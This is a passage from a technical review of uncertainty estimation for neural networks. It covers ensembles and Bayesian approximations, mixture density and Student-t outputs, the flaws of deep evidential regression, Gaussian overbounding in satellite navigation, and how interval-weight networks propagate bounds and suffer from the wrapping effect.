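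Ovadia and colleagues ruled out the explanation that an ensemble benefits only from having more weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. Because accuracy did not improve, the experiment can't show how a single network as accurate as an ensemble would compare. BatchEnsemble's small gains fit better with the explanation that ensembles benefit from differences between their members, because its members barely differ.

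The Monte Carlo results complicate the first explanation. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, yet two or three chains were only slightly better than one for the same amount of computation. For some photographs, the probability that a single chain gave the correct class alternated between near 1 and near 0. One connected region of the posterior can therefore contain very different functions. A Gaussian may fall short because it misses the winding shape of that region, and separate training runs may just be a convenient way to reach varied functions.

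The evidence for the second explanation is strongest for calibration. Dropout matched the ensembles' median calibration on CIFAR-10 in 2019, and the 2025 variational method went further. With good tuning, single-network methods can probably close much of the calibration gap. They have not matched the ensembles' gain in accuracy, and in Fort and colleagues' experiments their samples differed from one another much less than ensemble members did on unfamiliar images.

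### A good approximation may not give good uncertainty

Closeness to the posterior is separate from all of these measures. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, the Monte Carlo average used as the reference for the posterior was somewhat underconfident on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the factorised Gaussian were better calibrated, even though only the single network was further from the reference than the factorised Gaussian. The stochastic-gradient samplers matched the reference's confidence more closely.

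On corrupted images, the cyclical sampler was closer to the reference than the Langevin sampler but had lower accuracy, 76.4% against 78.8%. Bayesian predictions are guaranteed to be good on average only if the prior and likelihood are right and new data come from the same source as the training data. A method that reproduces the posterior accurately also reproduces the effects of a bad prior.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs depends even less on the posterior. The researchers measured how often a CIFAR-10 network was less confident about an unfamiliar image than a familiar one. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, this happened 88.1% of the time with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 85.3% with an ensemble. A specialised detector that measures distances between the network's features reached 99.1% without any distribution over the weights. Gillis and Trappenberg also rate several distance-based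 methods, which need only one run of one network, among the best for this task.

Some applications need uncertainty scores only to rank predictions. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a supervisor, a component that rejects predictions above an uncertainty threshold and switches to a safe alternative, such as stopping a self-driving car at the roadside. Its uncertainty score must rise with the probability or size of an error, but it doesn't have to be calibrated or come from a posterior. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the standard for judging variational methods and ensembles. That is a sound test of how well they approximate the posterior, but a supervisor's designer would learn more from the errors the supervisor catches on realistic new data.

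## What goes wrong when the errors are not bell-shaped?

Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. A network trained on the Gaussian likelihood learns only those two numbers. The Gaussian form fixes the rest of the shape, which has one peak, is symmetric, and has tails that fall away very quickly. Each of these assumptions can fail even when the predicted variance is exactly right.

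### Same variance, different shape

Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) the other half. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It peaks at 0, where the driver never goes, and puts 38% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5. A car that steered for the mean would hit the obstacle. A coverage test would not reveal the problem, because the 95% range, −1.96 to 1.96, contains both of the driver's paths.

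*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* found a related pattern in its errors. It averaged the predictions of 100 or more networks and trained another network to predict the standard deviation of the result. Averaging removed most of the random error and left a small bias at each input. A standard deviation can match the size of a bias but doesn't indicate its direction, so the errors, divided by their predicted standard deviations, clustered around −1 and +1.

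Skewed errors are a second problem. Suppose a bus never leaves early, and its delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 minutes. The Gaussian 95% range runs from 9.6 minutes early to 29.6 minutes late. It contains 94.8% of the delays, but all the misses are on the late side, where they occur 5.2% of the time instead of the expected 2.5%. Delays of more than 40 minutes are about 14 times as common as the Gaussian implies. A symmetric range doesn't show this skew, which matters to a passenger who has a train to catch and cares only about how late the bus might be.

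A heavy-tailed distribution may be symmetric and have a single peak, but very large errors are far more common than under a Gaussian. The usual example is the Student-t distribution, which has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, and heavier tails when this number is lower. With three degrees of freedom and the same variance as the Gaussian, it puts 95.9% of its probability within two standard deviations, against 95.4% for the Gaussian. However, about one error in 160 falls beyond four standard deviations, against about one in 16,000 for the Gaussian. Checking the usual 95% ranges would therefore miss a hundredfold difference in how often the errors that matter most for safety occur.

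### What the variance guarantees by itself

For any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/k² of the probability lies k or more standard deviations from the mean (Chebyshev's inequality). This is because the variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean. If a share p of the values is at least kσ away, those values alone contribute at least pk²σ² to the variance, so p can't exceed 1/k².

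Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 8/9 of the probability, about 89%, lies within three standard deviations of the mean, compared with 99.7% for a Gaussian. The extra 11 percentage points come entirely from the assumed shape. The inequality can't be improved without further assumptions, because a distribution with 1/18 of its probability at each of −3σ and +3σ and the rest at zero reaches the limit exactly. A guaranteed 95% range needs 4.47 standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96, which is too wide for many uses. The guarantee also requires the true variance, so it no longer holds if a network has underestimated it.

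### Mixture density networks

A more flexible formula can describe the shape directly. The mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop described in 1994, outputs several Gaussians for each input. Ghosh and Barnett (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks vs. Mixture Density Networks*, write its predictive distribution as

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x))

The weights πₖ are positive and add up to one. With K Gaussians, the network has 3K outputs, and it learns them all by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the mixture.

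In the driving example, suppose each answer also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single Gaussian has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.42 at best, while a mixture of two narrow Gaussians reaches −0.19. The geometric mean of the density at the observed answers is therefore about five times higher under the mixture. The mixture's mean is still 0, so a user who needs one answer should take the highest peak instead. The highest peak generally has no formula, so the computer has to search for it.

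A mixture can also test whether one Gaussian is enough. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* allowed each network in an ensemble to use two Gaussians. The Gaussians' weights separated clearly, and the researchers concluded that a single Gaussian described their data adequately.

Ghosh and Barnett argue that mixture density networks approach the true distribution faster than Bayesian networks do, but their theory doesn't settle this. It assumes that the truth is a Gaussian mixture, and it compares only upper limits on the error. As the number of training examples N grows, the data-dependent part of the limit shrinks faster for the Bayesian network (as 1/N) than for the mixture network (as 1/√N). One of their illustrations, a wavy curve with Gaussian noise, doesn't need a mixture, because the distribution of answers at each input has only one peak. A mixture also differs from a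 Bayesian network in what it describes, since it covers the scatter of the answers but leaves out uncertainty about the weights.

### Student-t outputs

When the errors have heavy tails, a simpler change is to replace the Gaussian output with a Student-t. The network predicts the distribution's centre and scale, and either predicts the degrees of freedom or uses a fixed value. Detlefsen and colleagues' method for inputs far from the training data uses a Student-t output.

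The Student-t also makes training much less sensitive to outliers. When both distributions have a variance of 1, an error e adds e²/2 to the Gaussian loss and 2 ln(1 + e²) to the loss for a Student-t with three degrees of freedom, ignoring constants. An error of 10 therefore adds 50 to the Gaussian loss but only 9.2 to the Student-t loss. The gradient with respect to the predicted mean has a magnitude of 10 under the Gaussian and 0.4 under the Student-t, where an error of 1 gives a gradient of magnitude 2. But the Student-t is still symmetric with a single peak, so it doesn't help with skew or multiple answers.

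### Evidential regression

A Student-t arises naturally when someone believes that the errors are Gaussian but is unsure of the mean and variance. Averaging over many Gaussians of different widths gives heavy tails. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, built a network on this idea. It predicts a distribution over the mean and variance, using four outputs γ, ν, α and β:

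- The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with parameters α and β.
- Given σ², the mean μ follows a Gaussian centred on γ with variance σ²/ν.

The prediction is γ. The aleatoric variance is the expected value of σ², which is β/(α − 1). The epistemic variance is the variance of μ, which is β/(ν(α − 1)). A single run of the network gives both, without sampling weights or training an ensemble. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the resulting Student-t distribution plus a penalty proportional to |y − γ|(2ν + α), which discourages confidence where the prediction is wrong.

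Amini and colleagues compared the method with ensembles and dropout on nine regression datasets and found that it had the best negative log-likelihood or was statistically tied for the best. It took roughly a quarter to a third as long to make predictions, but its average errors were sometimes larger.

The weakness is that four outputs describe a distribution with only three adjustable quantities. The Student-t depends on γ, α and the combination c = β(1 + 1/ν), so β and ν can change together without affecting the fit. The three settings in the table, all with α = 3 and c = 10, give exactly the same predictive distribution, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

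| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Penalty for an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |

The penalty does distinguish between them, because a smaller ν lowers it whenever there is any error. This effect is unrelated to the network's actual epistemic uncertainty. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the loss therefore pushes ν towards 0 whatever the data, which would make all the variance epistemic.

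They also explain why the method often seems to work. Large errors early in training reduce ν quickly, and this effect weakens as the fit improves. The final ν mostly reflects how slowly the network learned each region, and learning tends to be slower where the function is hard to fit. They trained 50 networks on a cubic curve whose noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The predicted aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, although the width of the Student-t was close to 3. In a test on estimating depth from photographs, the supposed epistemic uncertainty was nearly the same as the Student-t's width, which mainly reflects noise.

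### Is a ranking good enough?

Meinert and colleagues still consider the method valuable as a heuristic. If high uncertainty just means that a person takes over, its exact value matters little, and the method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues make the same distinction between relative and absolute values in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). They found that evidential methods do not faithfully represent the amount of epistemic uncertainty, though tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs need only a ranking. Shen, Ryu and colleagues conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that the methods succeed at such tasks despite poor uncertainty estimates. Adding uncertainty about the model helped but took more computation.

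The most thorough defence, *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), concerns classification. Liu, Gao and colleagues interpret the network's outputs as counts of imaginary observations that update a prior, which gives the training loss a Bayesian derivation. They accept that the resulting uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited data, and treat it as separate from uncertainty about the weights. This clarifies what the uncertainty estimate means, but it doesn't supply the missing information in regression.

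One practical repair is to tie two outputs together by setting ν = 2α. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, this outperformed the penalty and gave well-calibrated total uncertainty. In the example above, it would make ν = 6 and the epistemic variance 0.71, but the rule is only a convention. When the researchers removed part of the training range, the evidential uncertainties stayed flat across the gap, while those of ensembles and Bayesian networks rose. The predictions in the gap were still good, because the function varied little there. Even so, a flat uncertainty can't be used to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, so the defence of the method as a ranking tool doesn't always hold.

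A better fix is to measure the noise separately. If the noise variance in the example is 4, only the first row of the table fits. Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, did this for simulated CT scans. Wang first trained a network on the likelihood alone, then passed repeated noisy versions of each scan through it and measured how much the output varied. A second output learned to predict this variance from a single scan. On 30 new objects at five radiation doses, the predictions had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.95 with the variance measured over 400 repeats. The epistemic part is what remains after subtracting the noise variance, and Wang had no true value to compare it with. Wang ran the experiment only once, on tiny images, and few applications allow the measurement noise to be repeated at will.

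### Gaussian overbounding

Safety engineers in satellite navigation keep the Gaussian but drop the aim of matching the real errors. An aircraft's receiver calculates a protection level, a limit that the position error may exceed only with a specified, very small probability. An overbound is a Gaussian with at least as much probability in its tails as the real errors have. If F(x) is the probability of a real error of at most x, and G(x) is the same probability for the Gaussian, the conditions are

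G(x) ≥ F(x) wherever F(x) ≤ ½

G(x) ≤ F(x) wherever F(x) ≥ ½

Gaussian overbounds remain useful because position errors combine several sources, such as atmospheric delays and signals reflected off buildings, and adding Gaussians only requires adding their means and variances. If the errors are independent, symmetric and single-peaked, the sum of their overbounds also bounds the sum of the errors. Suppose ten such errors each have an overbound with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their average may exceed the limit in one direction once in 1,000 cases. The combined Gaussian gives a limit of 3.09/√10 = 0.98. If independence is not assumed, the safe approach is to allow each error a one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding its own limit, which gives a limit of 3.72.

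When errors are skewed or have several peaks, paired overbounding uses two Gaussians with different means, one for each tail. Real data cannot meet the tail conditions exactly, because the cumulative distribution of the recorded errors, F, reaches 1 at the largest error and a Gaussian's never does. Engineers therefore multiply the Gaussian's probability by 1 + ε, with ε around 0.0025.

Heavy tails are harder to bound. A Gaussian must be 1.46 times as wide as the Student-t distribution above to match its probability of errors beyond four standard deviations. To match it beyond ten, the Gaussian must be 2.8 times as wide, and no finite width bounds the whole tail.

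### Learning the overbound

A traditional overbound uses one distribution for all conditions, so the worst conditions set its width. In *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a network that uses the input to predict a separate Gaussian for each tail. The loss uses quantile regression to estimate the values that given shares of the errors fall below, and it requires the Gaussian to lie outside those estimates. It also penalizes the distance between the Gaussian and the estimates to keep the bound tight. They train five networks and use the most conservative bound for each tail.

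The table gives the distance between the lower and upper protection levels at a risk of one in 1,000 per side. The two-step method, an older technique, bounds the errors with a symmetric distribution and then bounds that distribution with a Gaussian.

| Errors | Actual | Two-step | Paired | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with several peaks | 23.8 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 28.6 |
| Troposphere delay, Hong Kong (cm) | 8.7 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
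| Reflected signals, city driving | – | 315 | 298 | 54 |
| Ionosphere delay during magnetic storms | – | 12.0 | 13.5 | 1.0 |

The learned bounds covered the real errors at every level checked in all four cases. An earlier learned method, which fits a Gaussian centred on zero to a single quantile, failed on at least one side in every test that included it. For the reflected signals, the average learned limits were 7.8 and 62.0, both above zero, so the bound also captured the direction of the error.

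The largest gains come mostly from using the inputs. For the reflected signals, the older methods fitted one distribution to all the data, while the network took each satellite's position and signal strength as inputs. In the artificial and troposphere tests, where no method had this advantage, the learned range was about 6% to 12% narrower than the two-step range. The ionosphere comparison is fairer because an existing aviation bound also adapts to conditions. That bound had a range of 3.5, while a learned bound with the same two inputs had a range of 1.1.

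The evidence that the bounds are safe is weaker than the evidence that they are tight. Liu and colleagues tested the input-dependent bounds by dividing each error by its predicted width and pooling the results, so wide bounds elsewhere could hide a bound that is too narrow on one street. Their guarantee also covers only the quantile levels used in training, unless further smoothness assumptions hold. With 100 evenly spaced levels, the outermost is near 1%, but the protection levels in the table concern the most extreme 0.1%.

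## How does a network with interval weights bound its predictions?

An interval neural network gives each weight a range instead of a Gaussian distribution, and it returns a lower and an upper bound for each prediction. Unlike a Gaussian overbound, these bounds assume no particular shape for the errors. Researchers have built networks with interval weights since at least 2000, originally to fit data given as intervals. In 2020, Oala and colleagues adapted the idea to estimate the uncertainty of a network that is already trained. *Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty* (Oala, Heiß and colleagues, 2021) develops the method further.

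### Carrying a range through the layers

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an interval, which has a lower and an upper end. To add two intervals, you add their lower ends and their upper ends separately. To multiply them, you multiply each end of one by each end of the other and keep the smallest and largest of the four products.

Multiplication is simpler when one factor can't be negative, which is true of any value that comes out of a ReLU unit. If a layer receives values between x_L and x_U, and its weights and biases lie between W_L and W_U and between b_L and b_U, its outputs lie between

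z_L = φ(max(W_L, 0) x_L + min(W_L, 0) x_U + b_L)

z_U = φ(max(W_U, 0) x_U + min(W_U, 0) x_L + b_U)

where φ is the activation function. A positive weight gives its highest product with the upper end of the input, and a negative weight gives its highest product with the lower end, so the formulas treat the two signs separately.

For example, a small trained network might multiply its input by 1, apply a ReLU, and multiply the result by −0.5. For an input of 2, it predicts −1. Interval weights could let the first weight be anything in [0.9, 1.1], with an added bias in [−0.1, 0.1], and the second weight anything in [−0.6, −0.4]. The hidden unit then lies between 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 and 1.1 × 2 + 0.1 = 2.3. Because the second weight is negative, the lowest output comes from the highest hidden value, −0.6 × 2.3 = −1.38, and the highest output is −0.4 × 1.7 = −0.68. The interval [−1.38, −0.68]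 contains the original prediction but extends slightly further below it than above.

If an input to the first layer is negative, the upper end of its weight interval gives the lower end of the product, and vice versa. For an input of −2, the lower end before the ReLU would be 1.1 × (−2) − 0.1 = −2.3.

For a single layer with fixed, non-negative inputs and no activation function, the width of the output interval is

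Σᵢ (w_U,i − w_L,i) xᵢ + (b_U − b_L)

The width therefore depends on the input. In the first layer of the example, the width is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 = 0.6 for an input of 2, and 4.2 for an input of 20. In a larger network, the interval is wide when the units attached to weights with wide intervals are active.

Interval widths add up faster than Gaussian standard deviations. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight can move by 0.1 in either direction. The output can then move by 10 in either direction, because the interval has to include the case where every weight moves by the full 0.1 in the same direction. If the weights were independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.1, the output would have a standard deviation of only 1, because most of the random deviations would cancel.

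### Fitting the intervals

Oala and colleagues start with intervals of zero width at the trained weights and then widen them by training. For a target y and output bounds L(x) and U(x), the loss for each example is

max(y − U(x), 0)² + max(L(x) − y, 0)² + β (U(x) − L(x))

The first two terms are zero if the target lies inside the interval. Otherwise they add the squared distance to the nearer bound. The third term penalises width, since without it the intervals could expand until they covered every possible value. With β = 0.01, a target of −0.9 in the example above gives a loss of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. A target of −0.5 lies 0.18 above the upper bound, so the loss is 0.18² + 0.007 = 0.0394.

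During training, each interval must continue to contain the original weight or bias:

W_L ≤ W ≤ W_U and b_L ≤ b ≤ b_U

This constraint guarantees that the original prediction lies between the output bounds. Training moves only the ends of the intervals, so the prediction never changes and the method can't make the network less accurate, whereas the variance output of a mean-variance network sometimes does.

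Oala and colleagues estimate that if one run of the original network takes K operations, the interval version takes 2K, because it needs one run for each bound. Monte Carlo dropout takes T × K operations, where T is the number of runs. Its inventors suggest at least 10 runs, and Oala and colleagues used 64 or 128 in their comparisons.

The factor of two is probably too low for ordinary software. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), which uses interval weights to certify changes to a model, reports that interval addition takes twice as much computation as ordinary addition, and interval multiplication four times as much as ordinary multiplication. The formulas above need only one product per weight for each bound, but standard matrix software computes the positive and negative parts separately, which makes four products in all. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network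 Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) found that a small network with interval weights took about four times as long to train as an ordinary network with two outputs, one for each bound. Four runs' worth of computation is still less than dropout needs.

Oala and colleagues also connect their loss to variational inference. If q can be any distribution inside the weight intervals, the output bounds limit how good or bad the data-fit term of the ELBO can be. The connection is loose because their limit contains the square of the interval's width, while the loss contains the width itself. The match also requires β = 1, which is at least 500 times the values they used.

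### The coverage guarantee

The loss also leads to a guarantee about how many targets the intervals contain. Suppose that training could raise the upper bound by a tiny amount d for every input. The width penalty would rise by βd. The average squared overshoot would fall by 2d times the average overshoot, where the overshoot is max(y − U(x), 0), the distance by which a target exceeds the upper bound. At the optimum the two changes balance, so

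average overshoot = β/2

The same argument applies to the lower bound.

The next step uses Markov's inequality, which rests on the same reasoning as Chebyshev's. If a quantity is never negative and its average is m, the probability that it reaches some value a is at most m/a. Setting a = λβ, the probability that a target exceeds the upper bound by λβ or more is at most

(β/2) / (λβ) = 1/(2λ)

The lower side adds the same amount, which gives

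P(L(x) − λβ < y < U(x) + λβ) ≥ 1 − 1/λ

With β = 0.01 and λ = 20, for example, widening every interval by 0.2 on each side guarantees that the intervals contain at least 95% of their targets. The constraint on the weights doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the average overshoot is at most β/2 if the constraint prevents the upper bound from falling further.

The guarantee applies to the widened interval. For the interval that the network actually outputs, λ is zero and the inequality guarantees nothing.

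It also assumes that training has reached the optimum and that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. The second assumption can fail even when the source of the data hasn't changed, because Oala and colleagues fit the intervals on the training data, to which the original network has already adapted. The network's errors are usually smaller on these data than on new examples, so the intervals can be too narrow, much as predicted variances collapse when a network fits its training points exactly. Fitting the intervals on held-out examples would avoid this.

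### Average coverage or coverage for every input?

In the main text of the 2020 paper, Oala and colleagues write the guarantee as a probability conditional on the input x, which would mean that it holds for every kind of input separately. But the derivation in their appendix averages over all inputs, so it proves only marginal coverage, which is all they claim in 2021.

The difference matters for rare inputs. If the widened intervals contain 95% of targets overall, the 5% they miss could all come from one unusual type of scan for which the intervals almost never work. The appendix limits how common such inputs can be. The share of inputs with coverage of at least 1 − α is at least 1 − 1/(λα). Guaranteeing 90% coverage for 90% of inputs requires λ = 100, which widens every interval by 100β on each side.

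In an image, the guarantee also applies to each pixel separately. At 95% coverage, an average of about 13,000 of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 × 512 scan can lie outside their intervals. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image and usually has one output bias for all pixels. Changing that bias shifts every pixel's bound together, so the bias alone ensures the balance between overshoot and width only on average over pixels.

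### What β does to the width

The condition on the average overshoot also determines the interval's width if we know the shape of the errors. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation s, an upper bound that lies u standard deviations above the mean has an average overshoot of

s [φ(u) − u (1 − Φ(u))]

where φ and Φ here are the density and cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. Setting this equal to β/2 and solving for u numerically gives the following results, assuming that the network can set its bounds freely:

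| β | Distance from mean to each bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02s | 1.94s | 95% |
| 0.1s | 1.26s | 79% |
| 0.5s | 0.35s | 27% |
| 0.80s | 0 | 0% |

For β = 0.1s, Markov's inequality guarantees 90% coverage once each side of the interval has grown by s, to 2.26s. If the errors are Gaussian, the actual coverage at that width is 97.6%, so the guarantee is conservative.

The last row of the table conflicts with the advice on choosing β. In both papers, Oala and colleagues recommend a value similar to the original network's mean absolute error, which is 0.80s for a Gaussian. For any symmetric noise of constant size, the average overshoot above the centre is exactly half the mean absolute error. If β equals that error, the average overshoot is already β/2 when the interval has zero width, so the best interval is a single point.

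Noise that varies between inputs helps only a little. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the inputs and 1.5 for the other half. The rule gives β = 0.80. The quieter inputs get intervals of zero width, and the noisier ones get 0.45 on each side, which covers 24% of their targets, so coverage over all inputs is 12%.

The researchers used much smaller values in practice. For reconstructing CT scans they set β to 0.0001, and the network's mean squared error was 0.00074, or a root-mean-square error of 0.027. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no squared error can exceed the absolute error, so the mean absolute error must have been between 0.00074 and 0.027. That makes β at least seven times smaller than the rule's value, and possibly 270 times smaller. They used 0.002 for sharpening blurred one-dimensional signals. *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors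 for Image Reconstructions* (Macdonald, März and colleagues, 2020) used 0.001 for removing noise from photographs. That noise had a standard deviation of 0.098, although the errors left after denoising should be smaller.

The intervals contained 89% of the targets for the one-dimensional signals and 76% for the CT scans. If the CT errors had been Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.027 at every pixel, a β of 0.0001 would have put the bounds about 2.5 standard deviations from the prediction and covered 99% of the targets. Part of the gap could be due to errors that differ greatly between pixels, incomplete training, or setting the widths on training scans when the test scans came from a different patient. A direct check would be to measure the average overshoot on new scans and compare it with β/2.

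Coverage also depends on the shape of the errors. For the exponentially distributed bus delays, with β = 1 (a tenth of their standard deviation), the best interval runs from 3.3 to 30 minutes. It extends much further above the mean than below it, so it captures the skew that a Gaussian misses. But it contains only 67% of the delays, compared with 79% for Gaussian errors at the same ratio of β to standard deviation. About 5% of delays fall above the interval and 28% below it. Many small misses below balance a few large ones above, because the loss equalises the overshoot on the two sides, averaged over all delays, rather than the number of misses.

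Replacing the squared overshoot in the loss with the plain overshoot would control the number of misses directly. At the optimum, P(y > U) would then equal β, which is the principle behind quantile regression.

### Are the bounds exact?

In 2021, Oala and colleagues described the output interval as "exact upper and lower bounds" on what the network could predict if its weights moved within their intervals. The bounds are exact for some small networks but not in general, because interval arithmetic stores a separate range for each unit but not how the units vary together.

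Suppose the hidden unit h from the first example, with a range of [1.7, 2.3], feeds two units that each copy its value, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The output is h − h, which is zero for every choice of weights. But interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent, so it subtracts the highest value of one from the lowest of the other, and vice versa, and returns [−0.6, 0.6].

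In a fully connected network with one hidden layer and a fixed input, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on each output, because each hidden unit has its own weights and the units can reach their extremes independently. With a second hidden layer, the bounds can become too wide because different units receive values from the same earlier units. Convolutional networks, such as the ones Oala and colleagues used for images, have this problem in an earlier layer because they use the same weight at many positions. If a shared weight in [0.9, 1.1] multiplies two neighbouring pixels that both equal 2, the difference between the results is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives it as [−0.4, 0.4].

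The bounds are still valid, or "sound" in software verification terms, meaning that no network with weights inside the intervals can produce an output outside the bounds. The true value can lie outside them, however, because soundness covers only what those networks would predict.

Computing the exact range takes much more computation. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) uses mixed-integer linear programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. These problems are NP-hard, so in the worst case the time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

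Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal instead used interval weights to shrink a large network before checking its safety. They merged groups of units and gave each merged connection a range that accounted for all the original weights. For example, if two units connect to two others with weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11, merging each pair gives a single connection with a weight in [14, 22]. This is the original range, [7, 11], doubled because two units used to send the signal. In tests on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, keeping more units made the bounds tighter but the calculation slower.

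Bounds that are too wide for the chosen weights do less harm in uncertainty estimation than in safety verification. The loss and the coverage argument involve only the final bounds L(x) and U(x), so training can compensate by narrowing the weight intervals. The greater harm is to interpretation, because part of an output interval's width may come from the arithmetic, so the width doesn't measure how much the predictions of similar networks differ.

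### Growth with depth

Guel and Ceberio, in *Exploration of Interval Neural Networks for Handling Uncertainty*, say that interval methods have received little research partly because of a fear that the intervals become too wide to be useful. Some of the widening reflects the real range of possible outputs. In a chain of ten units that each multiply their input by a weight in [0.9, 1.1], an input of 1 gives an output between 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59, and the weights can produce every value in that range. The rest of the widening occurs because the calculation treats related values as independent at every layer.

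Repeated rotation shows how quickly this second effect compounds. The possible pairs of two values that each lie between −1 and 1 form a square. Rotating the square by 45° moves its corners out to √2 ≈ 1.41 along each axis. Interval arithmetic can store only an upright box, so it replaces the tilted square with a larger upright one. Each further 45° rotation enlarges the box by another factor of √2. After eight rotations the original square is back where it started, but the intervals have grown from [−1, 1] to [−16, 16]. Mathematicians call this growth the wrapping effect.

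*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for random rotations (including reflections) of n values. Each layer multiplies the interval widths by about √(2n/π), but the true range grows by that factor only once, however many layers there are. With 100 units per layer, the factor is about 8, so after five layers the intervals are about 32,000 times as wide as at the start, while the true range is about 8 times as wide.

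Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, locate the source of the error in a linear network with fixed weights. If every input can move by ε in either direction, the true limits on how far the outputs can move, and those from interval arithmetic, are

true: |W₂W₁| ε

interval arithmetic: |W₂| |W₁| ε

where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive. In the true formula, positive and negative paths through the network can cancel before the bars apply. In the h − h example, the two paths have weights of 1 and −1, so the true total is 0, while interval arithmetic adds 1 and 1 to get 2.

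The two formulas agree only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. For a two-layer linear network with ten inputs and ten outputs, this generally leaves only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix free to choose. Mao and colleagues found that training on the interval bounds from the start brings networks close to meeting this condition but makes them less accurate. The method of Oala and colleagues can't benefit from such training, because each interval has to contain the weight that ordinary training produced.

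Intervals can grow exponentially even in a network that shrinks every disturbance. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe a system that repeatedly rotates a pair of values by 45°, shrinks it to 85% of its length and adds an input between −ε and ε. The true values never exceed about 4.7ε, but the intervals grow by 20% at each step and reach about ±23,000ε after 50 steps.

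Their results also show that repeating an update many times adds no wrapping in some networks. In Mamba, which reads text one token at a time, each update multiplies every value in memory by a number between 0 and 1 and adds something new. This avoids wrapping because the multipliers are never negative and don't mix the values. Intervals can still be loose within each step. For systems that do rotate their values, Xie and Alanwar show that circles can work much better than boxes, because a rotated circle still fits in a circle of the same size.

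### Restricting the intervals to the last layers

Oala and colleagues acknowledge that intervals can grow exponentially in very deep networks. They suggest training the intervals in small steps or using them only in the last few layers. Their CT experiment did both, with interval weights in the last twelve layers and a step size 75 times smaller than the original network's. Macdonald and colleagues used intervals in the last eight layers of a denoising network with 17 convolutional layers.

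The intervals in the earlier layers have zero width, so the method treats those weights as exactly right. The last-layer Laplace approximation has the same limitation.

Small networks trained with interval weights from the start can avoid the growth. Faza and colleagues did this for a physics problem in which the inputs were known only to within a range and the network had to predict the range of the solution. The part of the network with interval weights had four hidden layers. With 50 training examples, its intervals were on average 5.9 times as wide as the true ones, and the ratio varied greatly between cases. With 500 examples, they were 1.02 times as wide and covered 93% of the true range. This network learned all its weights together with their intervals and was trained on the correct ranges, so its success is only weak evidence that intervals added to an already trained deep network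 would avoid the growth too.

### Keeping track of shared terms

Affine arithmetic, which Krukowski and colleagues recommend, is a more thorough solution that records where each value came from. It writes the hidden unit from the example as h = 2 + 0.3e, where e can be anything between −1 and 1. Both copies of h contain the same e, so h − h is exactly zero. Fixed linear layers then cause no wrapping. If a ReLU unit's range crosses zero, the method replaces the ReLU with a straight line and adds a new variable to cover the error, so the expressions get longer as the network gets deeper.

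Interval weights add further terms. If the next weight is 1 + 0.1a, with a also between −1 and 1, its product with h is 2 + 0.2a + 0.3e + 0.03ae. The last term isn't linear, so it needs its own variable.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) handles interval weights with a related method called CROWN, which bounds each output above and below by linear functions of earlier values. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the boxes with shapes with more faces, which can follow the true range more closely but require more computation. In tests by Faza and colleagues, even standard CROWN, which uses fixed weights, needed much more memory than plain interval arithmetic.

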